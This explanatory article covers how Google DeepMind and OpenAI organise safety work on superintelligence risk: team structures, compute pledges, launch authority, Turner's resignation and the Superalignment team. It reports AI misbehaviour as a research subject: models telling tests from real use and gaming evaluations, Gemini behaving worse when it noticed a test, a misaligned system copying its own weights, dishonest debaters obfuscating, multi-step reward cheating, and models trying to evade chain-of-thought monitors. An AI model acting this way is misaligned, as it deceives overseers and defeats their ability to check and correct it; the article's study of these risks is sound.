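# Long-term risk from superintelligent AI as a concern inside AI companies

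## The concern, and the ways a company can organise work on it

Long-term risk from superintelligent AI is the possibility that AI systems far more capable than people will cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Several companies trying to build such systems, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have warned of this danger since their early years and have hired people to work on it. Those people have had very different amounts of money, computing power and influence over what their companies release, and at least one of their teams lasted less than a year.

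Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every intellectual field. Some writers set the bar higher, such as Fortune (2024), which described systems more capable than all of humanity combined. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a nearer milestone, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions of AGI vary, so a predicted date means little unless the reader knows which definition is meant. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for a system that equals or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) describes OpenAI's goal as building machines as smart as people or smarter.

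Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when people can no longer check what it does, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

### Why control might fail

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. They adjust a large network in many small steps towards outputs that score well, and for much of the training the score comes from human raters or from other models standing in for them. Raters can only reward what looks right to them. What looks right usually is right when the work is simple enough to check, but on harder work a wrong answer can look right, and training then favours whatever convinces the rater. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system whose confident answers stand up to human scrutiny even though the system has information that shows them to be wrong. They expect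 supervision to get harder as the gap in ability between system and overseer widens, especially at machine speed and scale, and they see no fundamental barrier that would hold AI at the human level.

An AI system could wipe people out without being hostile to them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog in 2015 that he thought an indifferent system, which would kill people while pursuing some other goal, was more probable than a hostile one. Salib, a law professor, argued that every advanced system of 2024 was already misaligned to some degree, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 posed no existential threat only because it was mediocre at hacking and bioterrorism. On this view, existing misalignment becomes dangerous as systems become more capable.

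The other half of the argument is that developers may not have time to learn from failures. Engineers usually make things safe by watching them fail and fixing the cause. Shah and colleagues point out that developers cannot do this for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, because they cannot wait to see one happen. They also find it plausible that AI systems will automate AI research, which would speed up the next round of automation and leave people very little time to notice a problem. Developers can test models before release instead, but this testing has become less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

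Many people who take the problem seriously think it can be solved. In a 2023 interview with TIME, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance that he and others would have solved it by 2028 at 70%. He said that later work had dealt with many of the difficulties early researchers foresaw, such as getting systems to understand human values. Shah and colleagues base their plan on the assumption that capabilities will not leap far ahead of the inputs that produce them, so developers can test their methods on each generation and correct them before the next. If that assumption fails, the lessons from weaker systems may not apply to more capable ones. Their plan also leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. This is a large omission, though they defend it on the grounds that they are planning for the next few steps rather than for arbitrarily capable systems.

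### What the concern leaves out

"Safety" at an AI company covers many jobs, most of which have little to do with superintelligence. A company could truthfully report hundreds of safety staff without employing anyone who works on loss of control.

Shah and colleagues sort the harms by their source. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm, for instance to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly, in a very broad sense, acts against its developer's intent. Mistakes involve no adversary. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations and systems, with no single party at fault. The long-term worry centres on misalignment, while faulty products are mostly a matter of mistakes, for which ordinary testing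 works well.

Bias is a different kind of concern because the model remains under human control. If a hiring model favours one group of applicants, people can measure the harm, contest it and withdraw the model. Bengio and colleagues left bias, privacy and copyright out of their 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of capability. That choice doesn't show which harm deserves more attention today.

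The risks of misalignment and misuse overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to an outside computer. Progress on one problem can also worsen another. A system that reliably does what its user wants is more useful to a user who wants to commit a massacre. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argued in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though in principle they need not. Company teams often handle both risks together, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how many people work on control.

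### How it entered companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second, and worried that large companies and governments might one day panic in secret and start an arms race. He also raised the subject with job applicants to see how they reacted because, he told TIME, "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers".

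Four years later, Altman made a related argument to Elon Musk, that if someone was going to build this technology anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google, which by then owned DeepMind, to do it first. That December, OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit with no need to generate a financial return. Its founders wrote that human-level AI could do society enormous good and that it was "equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society". The announcement contains nothing about extinction, so it is milder than Altman's blog of the same year. In 2023, Altman signed a public statement that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Former OpenAI staff had already founded Anthropic in 2021 because of the same concern.

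The people who brought this concern into industry were also building the technology they worried about. They needed some way to organise work on its risks.

### Four arrangements

A **dedicated research team** has its own head, staff and budget, and works only on safety. A long-running example is DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, which Legg had led since the company's founding, according to TIME. It works to ensure that powerful systems behave as their creators intend. This kind of research can begin well before products need it. Legg said in 2023 that the methods used on Gemini, the company's then forthcoming model, were much like everyone else's, and that more interesting ones might be necessary a generation or two later. OpenAI also had a team of this type, Superalignment, in 2023 and 2024.

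**Integrated safety work** puts safety staff inside the teams that build models, under the same managers. OpenAI moved in this direction in July 2026. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that chief research officer Mark Chen told staff the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the company's new VP of Research and Safety. Chen wanted safety work to influence decisions about models and launches earlier and more directly. Critics said that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. OpenAI fits this model only partly, because the safety teams kept their own head, Saachi Jain, at first on an interim basis, and only the person above them changed.

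An **evaluation unit** assesses how dangerous models are before launch. Aleksander Mądry set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023 to check models for "catastrophic risks" before public release (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). At Google DeepMind, according to Shah and colleagues, researchers choose a capability that would let someone do severe harm and build a set of tasks as a proxy for it. They set the score at which the danger begins, forecast when a model will reach it, and prepare safeguards before then.

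A frontier safety framework is a published company policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. To carry out its framework, a company needs people to run the tests and act on bad results.

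An **oversight body** sits above management and can overrule it. OpenAI's nonprofit board, as Salib described it in 2024, had a majority of members with no financial stake in the business, a primary duty to ensure safe AGI, and the power to hire and fire the chief executive. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, but it could not make the decision hold under pressure from employees and an investor. Most employees threatened to leave, the investor put a planned deal on hold, and Altman was back within five days. The safety-minded directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

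Companies combine these arrangements. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had a dedicated team (Superalignment), an evaluation unit (Preparedness) and a nonprofit board that oversaw both.

### Four measures

Names of teams reveal little, so it helps to ask the same four things of each.

*Staff* is the number of people and their seniority. It is the easiest measure to quote and among the easiest to inflate, because the label "safety" can cover many kinds of work.

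*Compute* is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, and research teams compete for it more than for anything else. Alignment researchers who cannot run experiments on large models can only work on theory and small models. OpenAI publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to its Superalignment team, but Jan Leike, who led the team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said on resigning that it had been "struggling for compute", so whether a team receives the compute it was pledged needs to be checked separately.

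A unit's *reporting line* is the chain of managers it answers to. If the manager who hears a warning also has a launch date to meet, they have to weigh the warning against the date.

*Launch authority* is the recognised power to delay or stop the training or release of a model. It matters that the power is recognised, so that people don't have to argue about who holds it just before a launch. In early August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached the level the company calls critical, as TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported. OpenAI had not said who ordered the slowdown, so outsiders could not tell whether the order came from a safety unit or an executive.

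These measures vary independently, as in the following invented example. A company has an Alignment Lab with eighty researchers and a tenth of the company's compute. The lab's head reports to the vice-president who also runs product research, and has no part in release decisions. The company also has a four-person Release Desk, which reports to a committee of the board and must approve every release, but gets only one week of borrowed compute before each launch. Shortly before a release, the lab finds that the new model behaves better whenever a request looks like a test. The lab's head sends a memo to the vice-president, who sets it aside until the next version. The desk would have refused approval if it had seen the memo, but no rule requires the lab to share it, and a week of testing is too short to find the same flaw. The model ships on time with the flaw, even though the company can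 truthfully say that it has a large, well-equipped safety team and a safety veto.

### The state of the evidence

Outsiders rarely see any of the four measures directly. They learn about them from former employees, unnamed sources in the press and the companies themselves, all of whom have an interest in how the story is told.

In August 2024 Fortune reported that of about 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI, about 16 remained. The figure came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit that April after losing trust in the company's leadership. It may well be right, but it is one former employee's estimate, and he was better placed to know who his colleagues had been than who had joined since he left.

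Sometimes the two sides directly contradict each other. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in early October 2026. It said in a statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. One of them, Tomek Korbak, gave a different account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. He wrote that a manager had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator it was his job to talk to, but that he believed the real cause was his warnings about safety. The company treats personnel matters as private, and Korbak says nobody gave him the reasons in writing, so outsiders have no record against which to check the two statements.

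Reports can conflict over whether a team still exists. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and handed its subjects to senior staff in other teams. TNW repeated the story and later admitted that it had not asked OpenAI for comment. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, presented the closure as fact. An OpenAI spokesperson then told ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026) that the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW added the denial to its story.

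Much of this dispute is about what counts as a team. Both sides agree that a different senior person is now responsible for each subject. In its denial, OpenAI gave the reporting line but not the headcount, compute or launch authority. Those details would have been more informative than whether the word "disbanded" applies.

Lists of closed teams should be read with the same care. In July TNW counted three dissolved safety teams at OpenAI: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. In August it left out Mission Alignment and called Preparedness the third.

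Team closures also get more news coverage than teams that carry on. Legg's safety team at DeepMind had existed for over a decade when TIME profiled him, and in April 2025 he was one of thirty authors on the plan by Shah and colleagues. There was no resignation thread or leaked memo to report. The public record is therefore most detailed for companies where people quarrelled and left, above all OpenAI. When little has come out about a company, its safety work may be stable, or it may have had disputes that never became public.

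## Google DeepMind: a safety research team inside a large company

DeepMind's founders wanted both a safety research team and legal limits on what Google could do with their technology. By 2021 they had failed to get the limits, but the research team continued its work and grew.

### The failed bid for independence

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the technology. DeepMind declined to name the board's members, so outsiders could not judge whether it did anything. Alex Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, quotes Hassabis as saying that the sale agreement also ruled out military and intelligence uses of anything DeepMind developed. Turner, a safety researcher at the company, resigned over this issue in June 2026.

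The founders then tried to loosen Google's control of DeepMind. Among other ideas, they sought a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the talks were over, the Wall Street Journal reported the next month in a story excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). He added that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. These executives know the business well, but they work for the company whose plans they may need to block.

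Hassabis has since said that he lost faith in formal structures. He explained why to Sebastian Mallaby for the biography *The Infinity Machine*, and Turner reproduces the passages in a longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Hassabis had first wanted safety guarantees that did not depend on trust. He came to think that "even if you have a governance board, it probably wouldn't do the right thing" under pressure, and that a charter written years ahead would set limits in the wrong places. So he worked on earning Google's trust, which would give him a say whenever a safety question came up.

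The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman gives Hassabis some support because it shows how weak boards can be, but it doesn't show that personal influence is effective. Turner objects that an executive involved in the decisions faces the same pressure as a board member, and also has shares in the company, friendships with colleagues and nobody watching. He adds that Hassabis came to favour relying on trust only after Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had refused him independence.

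### How the research team grew

Business Insider reported that early recruits to Legg's safety team included Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks, and Jan Leike, who later worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team. *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, a recruitment notice from before the 2023 merger, describes both teams' work. The Alignment Team studied how to prevent an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. The Scalable Alignment Team worked on getting very capable systems to do what people want, even when people find it hard to know what they want.

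In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*, described the merger as an effort to speed up progress and avoid falling behind. In August 2024 the safety team reported in *AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind* that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, which means it nearly doubled in about twenty months. A merger with that purpose might instead have taken resources from a group whose research had little to do with products.

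A small team can grow by a large percentage while adding few people. When a reader asked for the headcount, a team member replied that any figure between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. Given the team's growth rates, that implies between about 16 and 26 people at the start of 2023. The count excludes staff who work on present-day safety or on making models robust to attack, so it is a better guide to work on long-term risk than most company figures. The 30 to 50 range is roughly two to three times Kokotajlo's estimate for OpenAI in the month of the reply, though he may have drawn the boundary differently.

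By then the two older groups had become a single AGI Safety and Alignment Team, with a further branch called Frontier Safety that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team, and Legg was its executive sponsor. The team belonged to a larger organisation under Dragan. She was also responsible for Gemini Safety, which trains Google's current models to behave safely, and for a group that studies how to align AI with people who hold different values. Dragan therefore managed both long-term research and product safety, but the long-term researchers kept their own team.

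Shah headed the team by July 2026, when he and Farquhar told applicants in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that they would have access to frontier models and "substantial amounts of compute" (Farquhar and Shah, 2026). They did not say how much compute or how large the team was, and the estimate of 30 to 50 people is now more than two years old.

### What the researchers do

Shah and colleagues set out the team's plan in a 2025 paper. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) introduced the paper in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, warning that AGI could arrive within the coming years. The paper identifies four sources of harm. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and largely sets aside mistakes and structural risks. It proposes two lines of defence against a misaligned model. Developers first try to train the model to be aligned. They then assume that the training may have failed, and limit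 what the model can do by monitoring it and restricting its access.

*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes how far each has got. Much of the research on training deals with raters who cannot check an AI's answer. One method is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a weaker judge. The theory is that the judge can spot a false claim more easily when an opponent points to it. A dishonest debater can defeat this by splitting an easy problem into many hard ones, so that the opponent can't tell which one hides the flaw. In a variant the team published, the opponent assigns a probability to each claim instead of choosing one to attack. The dishonest debater must then say which probability is wrong, which its own obfuscation prevents it from doing. This is a theoretical result, and most of the team's practical work on debate remains unpublished.

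Another method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), changes how a model is rewarded. A model rewarded for a final result may learn to cheat over many steps, each of which looks harmless. MONA instead rewards each step separately, according to whether an overseer expects it to lead to a good outcome. The model then has no incentive to set up later cheating, even cheating the overseer would have missed. The drawback is that it also has no incentive to follow a good plan unless the overseer can see the plan's benefits.

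The second line of defence currently relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Shah and Farquhar recall that many researchers had dismissed it as useless for safety, because the written reasoning often fails to match how the model reached its answer. They replied that the mismatch tends to appear on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need the text. On a hard task it has to write out the steps to succeed, and sabotage serious enough to worry about would probably be a hard task. The team's experiments supported this, as models struggled to evade a monitor when they needed the chain of thought to do the task. The team has since worked with Google's security staff to build monitors into AI agents that Google uses internally.

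This defence may not last, because newer designs could let models do more of their reasoning without words. The team has developed a measure of how much unseen reasoning a design allows and published a roadmap for controlling models whose reasoning nobody can read. Farquhar and Shah expect these control measures to become essential to safety soon.

Tests for misalignment are less developed. The team takes situations from real use and adds an opportunity for sabotage that only a misaligned model would take. Shah and Farquhar doubt that this would catch a very competent schemer, though it might catch an early, clumsy one. They also published a finding that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it noticed it was being tested, because it thought the test was about strategy.

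The biggest change since 2024 is that more of the work is meant for production models. In 2024, a team member argued that concentrating only on practical safety would slow AGI safety research roughly tenfold, and that practical safety should not be the main activity while models were still weak. The researchers had also avoided Gemini's day-to-day problems, which they considered poor analogies for future risks. They now think current models resemble the ones that will automate AI research closely enough for fixes to carry over. A newer group called Deep Alignment works with the Gemini teams to get its methods into production. The team remains a separate unit, but it increasingly does the kind of work that integrated safety staff do.

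Farquhar and Shah say the team typically focuses on a system of roughly human intelligence that speeds up progress through other advantages, such as working faster. They concede that looking even this far ahead has probably made them late to useful work on present systems.

### Who decides on a launch

Google's Frontier Safety Framework connects this research to product decisions. When the first version came out in 2024, commentators noted that it contained no commitments. In its August post, the team acknowledged this, explained that the science was young, and argued that what mattered was whether people did the work. The team had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities and concluded with high confidence that the results ruled out extreme risk. That is a good answer for Gemini 1.5, but commitments matter for a later model, whose test results might be worse and whose launch date might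 be closer.

According to Shah and Farquhar, the second version of the Framework clarified which security and deployment safeguards Google should expect to need at each level of dangerous capability, and added a section on misalignment, a first for any company. The third added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. Version 3.1 created a tier for less severe risks, with lighter governance duties. Over the same period, the work spread from the AGI team to what they call "a huge number of teams across Google". They credit the Framework with getting Google to develop safeguards well before it needed them. Their example is probes, small detectors that check a model's internal signals for signs of misuse. To install them, engineers had to change many parts of Google's systems.

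An AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, sits above the research team. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page, the council guards against extreme risks from future AGI and works with a broader Responsibility and Safety Council, which applies Google's AI Principles and advises research and product teams. That description does not specify who makes the final decision on a release. The research team's role is clearer, as its members "advise executive leadership on safety", according to the job advertisement *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*.

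A co-founder's sponsorship can give the team's advice a lot of weight, but the team does not have authority over launches. Shah and Farquhar's account of two years' work does not mention a model that the team stopped or delayed. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Shah told Robert Wiblin that implementing safety measures amid a company's competing constraints was a bigger challenge than working out which measures to take. Implementing them would be easier if each release needed the team's approval.

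### Turner's resignation

The hardest public test of Hassabis's influence came from a military contract. Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to supply their models for "all lawful use", which would remove any limits the companies had set on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. Google had weaker grounds in its own rules for refusing, because in February 2025 Hassabis had co-signed a post that removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. He later said that the principles had not changed, since they had always been about benefits substantially outweighing harms. Turner replied that people commit to principles in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of them later.

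Turner first petitioned Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed basic red lines. About 250 colleagues signed the petition within a day or two. Dean had signed a 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, and in March he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

Turner then spent some of his holiday writing a 25-page counter-proposal. It would bar Google from supplying AI for systems that attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, or for turning bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation. The chief scientist would appoint a panel of seven senior staff to review military contracts, with two seats for Google's cloud business. The panel could delay a contract for up to ten days but could not veto it. If executives overrode the panel, all of Google's AI employees would learn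 of it in a yearly report. To dissolve the panel, executives would have to give notice and disclose its unresolved findings.

This was a modest request. Turner accepted Hassabis's argument that a board might fail under pressure, and tried to make sure that people inside the company would at least hear about it.

On April 1 Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but warned that a decision would take months. The senior staff never gave him an answer. In late April the press reported that Google had signed, and Turner learned of it from a group chat.

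The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose. It states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But The Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* notes that the contract denies Google any right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions. The contract also requires Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Turner left on June 9 and published his reasons on July 15.

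A Google spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had been receptive to Turner's ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*, a Romanian report. In May the company had said that it remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner responded in NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) that those commitments do not bind anyone. Both accounts can be true, because managers can be receptive to a proposal and still let it lapse. Google's statements do not explain why nobody gave him a decision.

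Turner warns readers that they can't verify how he characterises private conversations, and he is guessing when he says that Dean never threatened to resign. He also reports that in February Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though the company officially blamed a lack of resources. This counts against his case, because it suggests that review at Google can stop some projects.

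Most of this dispute was about weapons and surveillance. The research engineer Sofia Liguori also resigned later over current military work, not fears of an AI apocalypse, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Turner, however, connects the deal to loss of control. If Google's safety case depends on reading the model's chain of thought, someone with the right training has to read it. He expects the Pentagon to run the model on its own secure computers, where Google's staff cannot see the chain of thought and, by default, no trained overseer would read it. He is inferring this arrangement and has not seen it. If he is right, the team's main working safeguard against a deceptive model depends on the Pentagon in that setting.

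### Why the team has lasted

The team has clearly had protection. It had a co-founder as its sponsor, grew through a merger that Google carried out to speed up its products, and publishes results that reflect badly on Gemini. Farquhar and Shah report significant support from leadership. They also explain that Google benefits in return, because its reputation for seriousness gives its safety measures more weight with policymakers than the same measures would have elsewhere.

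It has also given managers little to fight about. Farquhar and Shah write that the team prefers knowledge to advocacy and sees its role mainly as producing evidence to settle factual disagreements and developing better techniques. They recruit people who like that approach. According to Wiblin's summary, Shah considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely. These views are reasonable, and people who hold them will seldom threaten to resign over a launch.

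Separating the two explanations would require a case in which the team asked Google to hold back a model that the company wanted to ship, and no such case is public. The Pentagon deal comes closest, but it tested one employee's campaign and the influence of a few executives. On the available evidence, the team's lack of power explains the quiet better than protection does. It does not explain the team's growth, since a company that merely tolerated its safety researchers would be unlikely to double their number. The team more likely grew because it is useful. It supplies tests, monitors and probes that Google needs, and nothing it has published suggests that this work has ever delayed a launch.

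Whatever protection Hassabis gave the safety team became less certain in August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive to become Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, as reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and reports to Pichai. Employees quoted in Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) thought the change pulled DeepMind closer to Google. When Kavukcuoglu took over, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), while OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models.

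## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI gave its new Superalignment team four years to work out how to control superintelligence, and pledged to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to the problem. Google DeepMind told applicants that its safety researchers would have substantial compute, but gave no figure. OpenAI closed the team after ten months, and people still disagree about what the company had promised.

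### The plan

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. In their announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they warned that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. They admitted that OpenAI had no way to steer such a system, because existing methods relied on human raters.

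In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike told Filan that Superalignment took over the work of one of OpenAI's two earlier alignment groups. That group studied problems that did not exist yet. The other group worked on making current models behave well. After ChatGPT's success, its work moved to other teams and came to involve more than a hundred people.

Leike and Sutskever did not know how to align a superintelligence, so they planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. Once they trusted this system, they would run it on a vast scale to align a more capable successor, which would then align the next. Leike expected to hand over the research task by task. He wanted AI to do at least 99% of the tasks, because the same people could then produce up to a hundred or even a thousand times as much research. He therefore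 planned for a small team. It had about 20 people in July 2023, and he thought it unlikely to pass a hundred by the end of the four years.

Much of the plan dealt with how to establish that trust. During training, AI assistants would help people evaluate work that was too hard to check unaided, an approach called scalable oversight. For example, a person who couldn't find every bug in a long program can often confirm one that an assistant points out. The team would then run automated searches for bad behaviour in the trained system and for signs of problems inside its network. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them. Leike compared this to hiring someone to test a building's security by trying to get inside and shake your hand.

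He worked backwards from the mid-2027 deadline. The team should know which techniques it would use by mid-2025 and have mostly finished the automated researcher by mid-2026, which would leave a year for aligning superintelligence itself.

Filan raised a common objection to this approach with Leike. A system that is good at alignment research has to be creative, plan towards a goal, and understand how AI systems go wrong. That combination sounds dangerous, so once anyone has aligned such a system, there may be little left for it to solve. Leike replied that it could do useful work on small, self-contained tasks, such as suggesting experiments to follow a finished paper, without long-term goals of its own. It could also be clumsier than a commercial product, since it would not have to compete in a market. He said the team could measure how good each model was at lying or at copying its own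 weights to an outside computer, and compare that with how much it helped.

This answer works only if AI develops the useful skills before the dangerous ones, and Leike conceded that the order was very hard to predict. He still gave some version of the plan an 85% chance of eventually succeeding. A play-money prediction market put the chance of success within four years, a harder goal, at 15%.

The announcement did not give the team a say over releases. Leike told Filan that the team was poorly placed to audit OpenAI's models because it was part of OpenAI. He worried about a scenario in which a launch was worth a billion dollars a week, a few experts were still uneasy, and the company kept postponing it one week at a time. He proposed getting much better at measuring alignment, which would help if the results were clear, but in his own example they were inconclusive.

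### What the 20% meant

At the top of its announcement, OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it repeated the pledge with a time frame, promising the same share "over the next four years" for work on aligning superintelligence. It called the new team its main basic research bet and said it expected many teams to contribute.

Leike told Filan that "secured to date" covered all the computing power OpenAI had access to or had ordered as of July 2023, but not what it would buy later. He thought this was still the largest investment anyone had made in alignment, and plausibly more than all the others combined. If the share had been much larger, people might have doubted that OpenAI could honour it and still train leading models.

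The pledge did not specify whether the 20% was a yearly rate or a total for the four years. As a hypothetical example, suppose the compute secured by July 2023 can supply 100 units a year. Alignment would get 20 units every year if the pledge is a yearly rate, but only 20 units over four years, or an average of 5 a year, if it is a total.

| Year | OpenAI's total compute | Share if alignment gets 20 units a year | Share if alignment gets 5 units a year |
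|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Many people remember the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, with no date attached. In year four of this example, a fifth would be 540 units, 27 times the amount under the yearly-rate reading and 108 times the amount under the other. Slower growth would narrow these gaps, but the pledged amount would still be a smaller share of OpenAI's total each year.

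The team did not know which interpretation of the pledge was right. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited a person familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI never set clear metrics. According to this source, the pledge could even have meant 1% or 2% for each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth. That schedule would have let OpenAI give the team almost no computing power until mid-2026 without breaking the pledge.

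There was a reasonable case for giving the team most of its compute late. In a 2023 interview with Wiblin, Leike said no existing alignment method was ready to run at scale. Demand for compute would be greatest once there was an automated researcher to run. He also said the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". For instance, Superalignment might develop a method, and another team might use most of the compute to scale it up.

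### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It had a much smaller share of the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between those reviews, researchers could ask for extra processors, known as "flex" compute, but managers routinely turned Superalignment down. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions.

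The sources spoke anonymously, some because OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back the equity of former staff who criticised it. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team got only about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary of the investigation by Tech Brew, a business newsletter.

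This figure is hard to compare with the pledge because the two percentages may be shares of different totals. If the 1% to 2% is a share of the compute secured by July 2023, then in the example above the team got 1 to 2 units a year, less than half the amount pledged even on the lower reading. If it is a share of everything OpenAI was running later, when the total might have reached 300 units, the team got 3 to 6 units a year, which is about the amount pledged on the lower reading but less than a third of the amount on the yearly-rate reading. The age of the hardware also matters, because the oldest 2% of the chips would do less than 2% of the work. Neither report includes compute that other teams may have used for aligning superintelligence.

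In a letter that Senator Schatz's office published, senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its 20% compute commitment and, if not, what percentage safety research was getting. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in the summer of 2024 that the company would keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He wrote that the commitment had always been for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman made the same point in a post that NDTV reproduced. Kwon did not say how much compute OpenAI had used for safety research.

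Leike's 2023 comments support OpenAI's claim that the compute was never reserved for his team. But Kwon also changed what the compute was for. In 2023, OpenAI pledged it for aligning superintelligence and described improving the safety of current models as separate, existing work. More than a hundred people helped make ChatGPT behave well. If their compute counts, OpenAI could reach 20% without any research on superintelligence.

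Nobody outside OpenAI can show that it broke the pledge as written, partly because the four years do not end until July 2027. The refused requests are harder to excuse than the small share of compute the team received. Leike had told Wiblin he was confident that the team could get more than the 20% if it had a good plan. Within a year, managers were turning down the team's requests for compute, though it was still far below that limit.

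### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team's best-known result appeared in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in December 2023. People who supervise a superintelligence will be less capable than it is. Nobody can test that situation yet, so Collin Burns and his colleagues tested a substitute in which a small AI model supervised a large one.

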